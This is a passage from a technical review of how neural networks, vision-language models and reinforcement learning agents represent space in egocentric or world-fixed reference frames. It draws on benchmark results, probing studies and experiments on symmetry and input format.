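| Model | Camera's frame | Reference object's frame |
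|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, told only the answer format | 4.51 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with detailed instructions | 5.39 | 4.16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, after training | 8.19 | 6.25 |
| GPT-4o, with detailed instructions | 7.34 | 5.91 |

Some of the gain may come from learning the style of the answers. This is less likely to explain the results of a test in which a simulated robot had to reach the right object. Given instructions such as "find the plant right of the sofa", the robot succeeded in 78.3% of trials with the trained model and 56.7% with the untrained one. When the sofa faced the robot, the trained model succeeded in all ten trials and the untrained model in none.

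When a wheelchair faced away from the robot, however, the trained model succeeded in only five of ten trials and the untrained model in all ten. The wheelchair's left and right match the camera's in that case, so the untrained model could use the camera's. Chen and colleagues also scored these instructions by the object's left and right, so a user who meant the camera's right would sometimes get the wrong plant.

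### Questions that name another viewpoint

Models also make mistakes when the question specifies whose view to use. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a monkey looks at a card from the side opposite the camera, and the model must choose which of four options shows what the monkey sees. Of 103 models, 91.3% scored below the 25% expected from guessing. In about 76% of the errors, the model chose the card as it appears from the camera. If the errors were random, that option would account for about a third of them.

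*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) varied the angle between the camera and a figure in the scene. GPT models mostly became less accurate as the angle grew. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, succeeded at 0° and 180° but failed at angles in between. Swapping left and right whenever the figure faces the camera would produce this pattern without any rotation.

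These two studies tested only behaviour, and a wrong answer does not show which reference frames the model represents internally. A model that gives the camera's view may never have computed the monkey's view, or may have computed it but not used it.

### Removing the image and rebuilding the scene

To find out why person-centred questions are hard, Wang and colleagues withheld the image, so Qwen2.5-VL 7B had to answer from the question text alone. Its accuracy fell by 14.8 percentage points on camera-frame questions but rose by 1.12 points on person-centred ones. They infer that the image misleads the model. Captions in the training data rarely specify whose left is meant, so the model learns to associate "left" with the left of the picture, and this association competes with the person's frame.

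A simpler possible explanation, though, is that the image was useless to the model rather than misleading. With the image, the model scored 36%, 36% and 26% on the three person-centred tasks, where guessing would give 25%, so it had little accuracy to lose. Its score on a two-choice task about an object's own left and right is better evidence of interference, because it scored 35%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

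Their remedy does the conversion outside the model, in three steps:

- Separate vision programs find the relevant objects and estimate their positions in three dimensions.
- The system puts the origin at the reference person and sets the forward axis by the direction of the head. For a question such as "standing at the table, facing the door", the forward axis runs from the table to the door.
- The model receives the converted coordinates as text, without the image, and answers from them.

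The conversion uses the same subtraction and rotation that give an agent's egocentric vector, but in three dimensions and with the reference person in place of the agent. If the first new coordinate is positive, the bag is on the man's right.

Average accuracy on six person-centred tasks rose from 32.9% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 39.8% to 50.8% for GPT-4o. Guessing would score 34.0%. Accuracy on camera-frame tasks also rose, by 2.2 to 8.3 points depending on the model. The conversion is exact, so the many remaining errors must come from estimating the positions and facing directions or from reasoning about the coordinates. Putting the image back for the last step changed average accuracy by only about 1.5 points, which suggests that the image does little harm once the model has usable coordinates.

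*Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation* (2025) had already proposed a related method, which restates a question about another viewpoint as a question about the camera's viewpoint. Neither method shows which frames the model encodes by itself.

### Recognising a place from a new direction

*4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) tests for allocentric memory, in the world-fixed sense, with a version of the Four Mountains Test. The four answer pictures have different lighting and share one viewing direction, which is either the original or rotated from it by 45° to 180°. Chance accuracy is 25%.

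| | Original direction | New direction | New direction, less similar alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human participant | 100% | 82% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 31% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 39% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 90% | 19% | 25% |

To measure similarity, Frey rotated one layout until it matched the other as closely as possible, then averaged the distances between corresponding peaks. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the typical distance to the nearest alternative was 6.8 metres in the second column and 31.4 metres in the third. The paper concludes that the models have an allocentric map that is too coarse to separate similar places.

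The improvement shows that these two models use some information about layout, but not that they have a map, because all five pictures are available at once and a model could compare them in pairs. Pooled over 16 models, accuracy was 15% at 135° but 23% at 180°. Frey suggests the higher accuracy at 180° may come from matching a picture with its mirror image. Larger models were no better at handling rotation. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5-VL model, accuracy rose from 30% to 75% for the original direction and fell from 29% to 20% for new ones.

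### Position codes inside vision-language models

Most work on internal codes concerns positions in the image. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) placed objects at each point of a grid and recorded the activations at the word for the object. Averaging over many objects removed what was specific to each one and left a "spatial ID" for each grid position. The activations for the word "left" were closer to the IDs from the left side of the grid. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) extended this method to scenes described in text, labeling each object by the position the description implies rather than by the order of mention.

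The position code extends beyond the part of the image that shows the object. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) swapped activations between images in which two coloured squares had changed places. Swapping only the activations for the squares did not reliably change the model's answer about their order, and the paper concludes that information about the order is spread over the background.

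A prompt can also change how a model encodes an image. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) asked questions such as "What shapes are above the green square?" before showing the image. In the middle and late layers, a linear probe could identify which object the question was about, but probes performed at chance when the prompt contained no question. Subtracting this "relevant" signal from the correct object and adding it to a different one nearly always switched the model's answer, and random changes of the same size were less effective. A prompt that names the man's viewpoint might similarly change how the model encodes the bag, but the experiment tested only relations in the image.

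Leonard and Murray looked for the other information the conversion needs, the direction a person faces. The model LLaVA-1.5 13B answered all their questions correctly when the figure faced roughly the same way as the camera, and none when it faced the other way. Yet some of its units responded differently to the two cases, and their average activation changed gradually as the figure turned. The model therefore seems to encode facing direction without using it properly. In behavioural tests, *Beyond Recognition* (2025) similarly found that models that correctly reported a figure's orientation could still misjudge its view.

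The evidence from units is limited. About one unrelated unit in twenty would pass the significance test by chance, and a unit that responds to a visible face would also pass. The researchers did not test whether changing the activations changed the model's answers. They trained the model to use new tokens for the positions of the shoulders and hips and for the facing direction, which raised its accuracy on the opposed views from 0% to at least 95%. Training with the same information in ordinary words raised it to 85%.

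A linear probe could test whether a model has computed the man's frame. Let s be +1 if the bag is left of the man in the picture and −1 if it is right of him, and let f be +1 if he faces away from the camera and −1 if he faces it. The bag is on his own left when s × f = +1. No weighted sum of separate signals for s and f gives this product, as with the colour of discs in Othello-GPT. A single linear probe that identified the man's own left whichever way he faced would therefore be good evidence that the model had converted positions to his frame. Neither the studies of image positions above nor Leonard and Murray make this comparison.

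### Keeping track of turns in text

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, tested models using only text. For example, the text might say that you see a plate, turn left by 90° and see a faucet, then turn right by 180° and see a wardrobe. If you now turn left by 90°, you see the plate again. People solved every problem. Qwen3-VL 32B solved 96.6% when it could reason in text first and 70.0% when it had to answer immediately. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL 7B solved 48.7% without reasoning.

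Linear probes identified the direction and angle of the latest turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers. They were much less accurate at identifying the heading relative to the starting direction, which stays fixed to the room throughout the problem. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, accuracy for heading rose through layers 1–20 and fell in layers 21–28. A linear probe cannot easily get the heading from the turns alone, because "right by 90°" and "left by 270°" lead to the same heading. The accuracy that the probes did reach is therefore some evidence that the model computes a heading.

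The researchers next looked for the parts of the model that determine the answer. They ran it on pairs of problems that differed only in the direction of the last turn and swapped the output of one attention head at a time. A few heads, mainly in layers 21–28, affected the answer. Switching these off sharply reduced accuracy, while switching off random heads did not. One head attended to all the candidate objects, and later ones attended to the object the model would name.

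Yang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes its heading but fails to connect it with the right object. The weak heading probes suggest another possible cause, which is that the model often gets the heading wrong. The experiment also doesn't show which reference frame the model uses. Instead of its heading, a model could store each object's egocentric bearing and update every bearing at each turn. Reversing the last turn changes both the heading and those bearings, so the swap would affect either kind of code.

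### Maps and routes in text

*Represented but Not Used* (2026) studied language models that receive a map as text. It trained linear probes to classify each of 25 grid cells as free, blocked or unrevealed. The probes classified 97.9% of cells correctly in Qwen2.5 32B and 96.3% in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 60.7% for a baseline that always gave the most common label for each position. They got the whole map right in 79.0% and 72.2% of cases, while the baseline never did. The labels are tied to fixed grid cells, so the test doesn't compare this encoding with one centred on the agent.

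Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also studied GPT-OSS-20B on text grids. They found that the model nonlinearly encodes a coarse map of the agent's and goal's positions. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly affect how well the agent navigated.

Models can also learn a map from routes alone. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) trained a model on walks through small grids, and a linear probe could read each location's coordinates from the late layers. Vafa and others (2024) studied a larger case, a 48-layer transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was written as a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" and "SW". But they concluded from the routes the model produced that it had not learned the street map.

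Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's activations and found an accurate map after all. At layer 18, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new data. They then changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, this made the model's next move correct for the new position in at least one case.

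The model encodes its destination as a compass direction from the current intersection. The researchers could read this direction from the layer 16 activations with a typical error of 18°. When they set the signal to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over 12 moves, also with a typical deviation of 18°. When they removed the signal, the taxi's moves remained legal, but distant destinations became much harder to reach. The goal code therefore has its origin at the taxi and its axes aligned with the compass, while the position code is fixed to the city.

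Interference between the codes for different intersections caused the bad routes. The model has 4,516 of these codes, but 90% of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions, so a signal for the wrong intersection can override a weak signal for the true position. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, the probability of illegal moves fell substantially, which suggests that the model's behaviour had been poor evidence about its map.

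Neither code is egocentric, but the task did not require an egocentric code, because the moves were given as compass directions. Training the same network on routes written as "left", "right" and "straight on" would show whether it learns to track the taxi's heading.

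## What determines the frame a network learns

A network's internal frame often matches its task. For example, the taxi model has a goal compass, and its moves are compass directions. But a match does not show what caused it. To establish a cause, researchers have to change one feature of the network or its training and then test which frame the activations use. Many experiments make such a change but measure only performance, so they show which frame helps but not which one the network uses.

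### Symmetry between players and between viewpoints

The usual explanation for Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" is a symmetry in the rules. Let s be a position, including whose turn it is, and let g be the operation that changes the colour of every disc and passes the turn to the other player. If L(s) is the set of legal moves, then

L(g·s) = L(s)

Reversing the signs of both the colour c and the turn t leaves ownership, m = c·t, unchanged. A network that encodes ownership can therefore use the same weights for both players, whereas one that encodes colour needs separate weights for Black's and White's turns or must compute ownership first.

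The saving comes from short patterns of discs, such as a row of three, which can easily appear on both players' turns. Whole positions hardly ever recur with the colours swapped. Each move adds one disc, so unless someone has passed, Black moves with an even number of discs on the board and White with an odd number. Swapping the colours and the turn doesn't change the number of discs, so the resulting position can't occur without a pass.

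Hazineh and colleagues call ownership the more natural choice because the rules of Othello depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. Researchers offered this explanation after they had found that Othello-GPT encodes discs by ownership. The interventions on Othello-GPT show that it uses this encoding, but not why it learned it. A direct test would train new networks on variants of the game in which Black and White trap discs by different rules. The advantage of ownership over colour should shrink as the two sets of rules become more different.

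The taxi model provides some indirect support. Beckmann and colleagues sorted its intersections into 104 groups by the moves they allow. For 91% of intersections, the model's code was more similar to the average code of the intersection's own group than to that of any other group. Training a network to predict moves seems to favour similar codes for states with the same legal moves, such as s and g·s in Othello.

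Rotating an agent together with its surroundings is the spatial counterpart of swapping the colours. Suppose everything turns by an angle α and shifts by b, so that x becomes R(α)x + b, p becomes R(α)p + b, and the heading becomes θ + α. The shift cancels in the subtraction, and the egocentric vector becomes

R(−θ − α)R(α)(x − p) = R(−θ)(x − p) = e

In the earlier example, the agent stood at (2, 1) facing east, with a chair at (5, 5), which gave e = (3, 4). If we turn the whole scene 90° to the left about the corner of the room and move it six metres east, the agent is at (5, 2) facing north, and the chair is at (1, 5). The chair is still three metres ahead of the agent and four to the left.

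Derstroff and colleagues prove this for any rotation and shift, and for velocities as well as positions. With body-relative actions, the best action also stays the same, so a single rule covers every rotated copy of a scene. With compass actions, the best action has to turn with the scene, and the policy π must satisfy

π(g·a | g·s) = π(a | s)

where g now stands for the rotation. This property is called equivariance.

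### Where the symmetry argument fails

Swapping the colours in chess is not a symmetry on its own because white and black pawns move in opposite directions, so Leela's designers also turn the board. Fixed features of the world can break rotational symmetry too. If food is always at the north end of a room, rotating the agent and the furniture but not the food changes the agent's best route. An agent that knows only where the furniture is relative to itself cannot detect the rotation.

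A symmetry also helps only if it relates situations the agent encounters. Derstroff and colleagues trained the same transformer in the game Tag with the origin placed on different objects.

| Origin of the coordinates | Catches in 500 steps |
|---|---|
| The player | 22.4 |
| The target | 20.7 |
| A fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| A distractor that moves around | 0.7 |
| Absolute coordinates | 1.8 |

The proof holds for all four objects, but only two of them helped. Coordinates relative to a landmark help the agent if the whole arena moves, which never happened in training. Chases in different corners were constant in training, and they look alike in coordinates relative to the player.

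Derstroff and colleagues expect relative coordinates to help less when the world frame is part of the task. With the transformer, relative coordinates improved scores in every Atari game tested except Kangaroo and Pong. A single poor training run explains the Kangaroo result. Pong may be harder without absolute positions, but the researchers say they need more data to be sure.

World coordinates can also work better. *Allocentric Memory, Egocentric Acting* compared two ways of labelling the cells of a drone's map on the same flights. Using fixed map coordinates instead of positions relative to the drone reduced the error by 8.91 metres and raised the success rate by 4.41 percentage points. The gap in success narrowed to 2.08 points when the drone had to keep to a target after choosing it, so part of the egocentric version's disadvantage seems to come from predictions that changed as the drone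 moved.

### The format of observations and actions

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), Labash, Aru and colleagues compared input formats in a task modelled on experiments with chimpanzees. A subordinate animal shares a grid with a dominant one and a piece of food. The subordinate gains 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant animal cannot see the food, but loses 1,000 if it can. The subordinate also loses 0.1 points for each step. The network controls the subordinate and receives the positions of the animals and food either in fixed coordinates or relative to the subordinate's position and heading.

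The researchers first trained the network only to judge whether the dominant animal could see the food at the start of a trial. With fixed coordinates, it was over 90% accurate after four passes through the training data, but with egocentric input it reached only about 83% after 20.

The order reversed when the network had to learn from rewards whether to fetch the food or leave it alone. Labash and colleagues tested both input formats with both compass and body-relative actions, and only egocentric input with body-relative actions worked well. That agent ate the food in 93.38% of the trials in which it should have, and avoided it in 99.3% of the others. For fixed coordinates with compass actions, they report two conflicting figures for eating the food, 78.49% and 32.59%. The lower figure probably belongs to egocentric input with compass actions, the only combination with no other result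 in the text.

Labash and colleagues explain that an agent needs its heading to choose compass actions, and that egocentric input omits it. They suggest that agents with fixed coordinates must also take their heading into account, but those agents can ignore it when their actions are compass directions. It is more likely that these agents have difficulty because they must subtract their own position from the food's, whereas egocentric input already gives the food's position relative to the agent.

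The data also partly explain the advantage of fixed coordinates in the first test. The subordinate always started in the leftmost column, facing east, and the dominant animal and the food always appeared in the same 5 × 5 block. In fixed coordinates, each arrangement of the dominant and the food looked the same whichever row the subordinate started in, so a random split would put nearly every arrangement in both the training and the test data. In egocentric coordinates, the arrangement shifted with the starting row and could fall anywhere in a block of 75 cells. Because the subordinate's heading never varied, this test measured how much shifts hurt performance but didn't test rotations.

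The study shows that the format affects how easily a network learns, but it does not show which frame the network uses internally, because its linear decoders tested only whether the activations indicated that the dominant animal could see the food. Two other experiments examined the units themselves. In Wang and colleagues' grid and place model, the frame of the motion signal did not determine which types of unit appeared. Wang and colleagues suggest that successive observations already contain enough information about movement. But in Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's guidance task, place-like units appeared only with compass actions.

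### How many states each format needs

Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022), in *Space is a latent sequence*, also changed the format and then examined what their model had learned. The model is a graph of hidden states linked by actions. Each state produces one fixed observation, but several states, called clones, can produce the same one. Two squares that look alike can therefore have separate states if different observations follow them. The researchers trained the model on 50,000 steps through a 7 × 7 room in each format.

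| | Compass format | First-person format |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | left, right, up or down on the map | forward, turn left, turn right |
| Observation | a label for the current square | a view four squares long and three wide |
| Distinct observations | 9 | 117 |
| Learned states per square | 1 | 4 |
| Total states | 49 | 196 |

A state has to predict what follows each action. Moving up on the map from a given square always leads to the same next square, so one state per square is enough. Moving forward from the middle of the room can lead to any of four squares, depending on the heading, so the first-person format needs a state for each heading. The model had 50 clones available for every observation, so training, rather than a preset limit, determined how many states it used.

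The first-person format still produced a world-fixed map rather than an egocentric code, since each of the 196 states stands for one square and one heading in the room. The researchers changed the observations and the actions together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

The count of 196 also depends on the agent being able to tell the walls apart. If all four walls looked the same, a quarter turn of the room would change nothing the agent could see. The 196 combinations of square and heading would then form groups of four that no sequence of views could separate, and the smallest accurate model would have 196 / 4 = 49 states. Each state would stand for a pair of distances, such as "wall two squares ahead and three squares to the left", which is an egocentric boundary code. Marking one wall would bring back all 196 states and make the code allocentric, so in this calculation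 the symmetry of the room determines the frame even though the format stays the same.

A simulation by Raju and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their model learned two identical rooms and used the same clones for matching places in both, even after the researchers turned the rooms to face opposite ways. When they added a head-direction signal to the input, the model used separate clones for the two rooms, as rats have separate place fields in such rooms.

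### Convolution and views centred on the agent

In a convolutional layer, moving an object across the image moves the activations it produces by a corresponding amount, so the layer starts with a screen-fixed code for position. This probably explains the maze-solving network's screen-fixed code for the cheese, but that study did not compare the network with one that had a different architecture.

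The layers that turn these activations into actions often have separate weights for each position. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020) illustrates the consequence with an agent that learns not to walk into a wall on its left. The agent's position is entry 15 in the network's input at one place and entry 29 further along the same wall. Learning at the first place changes the weights for entry 15, which hardly helps at the second. In a view centred on the agent, a wall on its left always occupies the same entry, so the agent needs to learn to avoid it only once. However, the centred grid has to be nearly twice as wide and high as the level to show all of it wherever the agent stands.

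Convolution alone does not make an agent robust to shifts of the image. When Derstroff and colleagues shifted the image in Atari games without changing the objects' relative positions, a convolutional agent lost 88% of its score. A transformer with absolute coordinates lost 50%, and one with coordinates relative to the player lost about 1%.

*Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Ye, Khalifa et al., 2020) tested centred and rotated views with agents that used convolutional networks. Rotation turned the image so that the player's character always faced up, and cropping kept only the area immediately around the character. In Simple Zelda, the key and door were always to the left of the start in training and to the right in testing. In the full Zelda game and Solarfox, the agents trained on five levels and then played new ones. The table shows how often the agents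 won in testing.

| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.4% | 49.0% |
| Rotated | 70.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Centred | 3.8% | 1.0% | 86.1% |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0% | 0.9% | 55.1% |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9% | 5.2% | 90.7% |
| Centred, rotated and cropped | 62.9% | 22.0% | 86.4% |

The best view depended on the game. Simple Zelda required agents to stop relying on a fixed direction, so rotating the view helped most. In Solarfox, centring the view helped most because a spaceship has to avoid bullets and the edges of the screen, so its distance from them matters. Rotation alone made Solarfox harder to learn, even on the training levels.

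A network can recover a world direction from egocentric input if any detail reveals it and the training rewards depend on it. In early trials of Simple Zelda, agents with egocentric views (centred, rotated and cropped) still went towards the side where the key had been in training. Ye and colleagues concluded that the network was inferring the original direction from the pixels of the character, which turned with the rest of the image. They replaced the character with a plain square to remove this cue.

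A view centred on the agent can improve generalisation even when it slows learning. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019), agents in a grid world received either a fixed 9 × 9 view or a 5 × 5 view centred on themselves. The centred view made the training task harder but significantly improved performance on new tasks. Seeing less of the world did not alone produce this benefit. The paper attributes the improvement to the agent's constant position in the image, and suggests that this position need not be the centre.

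### Training data and equivariant networks

The simulations by Franzius and colleagues are the best evidence that training data can determine the internal frame, because changing only the virtual rat's movements switched the network from place-like to head-direction units. The frame also depended on which moments the network learned from. With the same movements, units that learned throughout became mostly place-like, while units that learned less during fast turns became mostly tuned to heading.

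Training also affects the codes in animals. In the experiment by Gobbo and colleagues, the egocentric group of rats had a smaller share of place cells and more firing fields per cell on average, although the difference in firing fields was not significant in a more cautious analysis.

Training on a sequence of views can make egocentric predictions agree with one another. *ScheNav* (2026) describes a robot navigator that predicts a map of distances from its own viewpoint. When the navigator was trained on separate snapshots, its predictions before and after a turn of at least 90° disagreed in world coordinates, with a correlation of −0.15. Training it on whole journeys, penalizing such disagreements and changing the prediction target together raised the correlation to 0.80 and cut reversals of direction from 45.6% to 10.1% of cases. These figures describe the network's output, and its internal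 representations may have changed less.

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. If the copies rotate a room at random, an agent searching for food can no longer rely on the food being to the north, but it can still use the food's position relative to itself or to a landmark. The labels have to change with the scene. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) mirrors images and swaps "left" and "right" in their instructions where they give a direction, but not in phrases like "stop right before the door". Such direction words appear in 87.8% of its 57,513 training instructions. The method leaves compass words unchanged, although a true mirror image would also swap one pair, such as east and west.

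Augmentation encourages a network to treat rotated or mirrored scenes consistently, while the design of an equivariant network ensures that it does. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) restricted a network's weights so that reflecting or rotating its input always changes its choice of action to match. These networks learned faster than ordinary ones at balancing a pole on a cart, in a grid world and in the game Pong.

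A network can be equivariant to rotation and still have an allocentric code. For example, it could have four versions of a unit, each responding to a wall in one compass direction, and a quarter turn of the scene would move the activity from one version to the next. The axes stay fixed to the world, but whatever the network learns about walls to the north also applies to the other three directions. In an egocentric code, turning the agent and the scene together would leave the activity unchanged.

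Strict equivariance can also be wrong for the task. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) places fixed obstacles in a grid world but leaves them out of the agent's input. A move that works in one position may then fail in the position a quarter turn away, but a strictly equivariant network has to treat the two alike. The paper's agents are only partly equivariant, so they can learn such exceptions. Adding obstacles breaks the symmetry further, and probing the agents' activations at different numbers of obstacles would show whether their internal frame changes as well.
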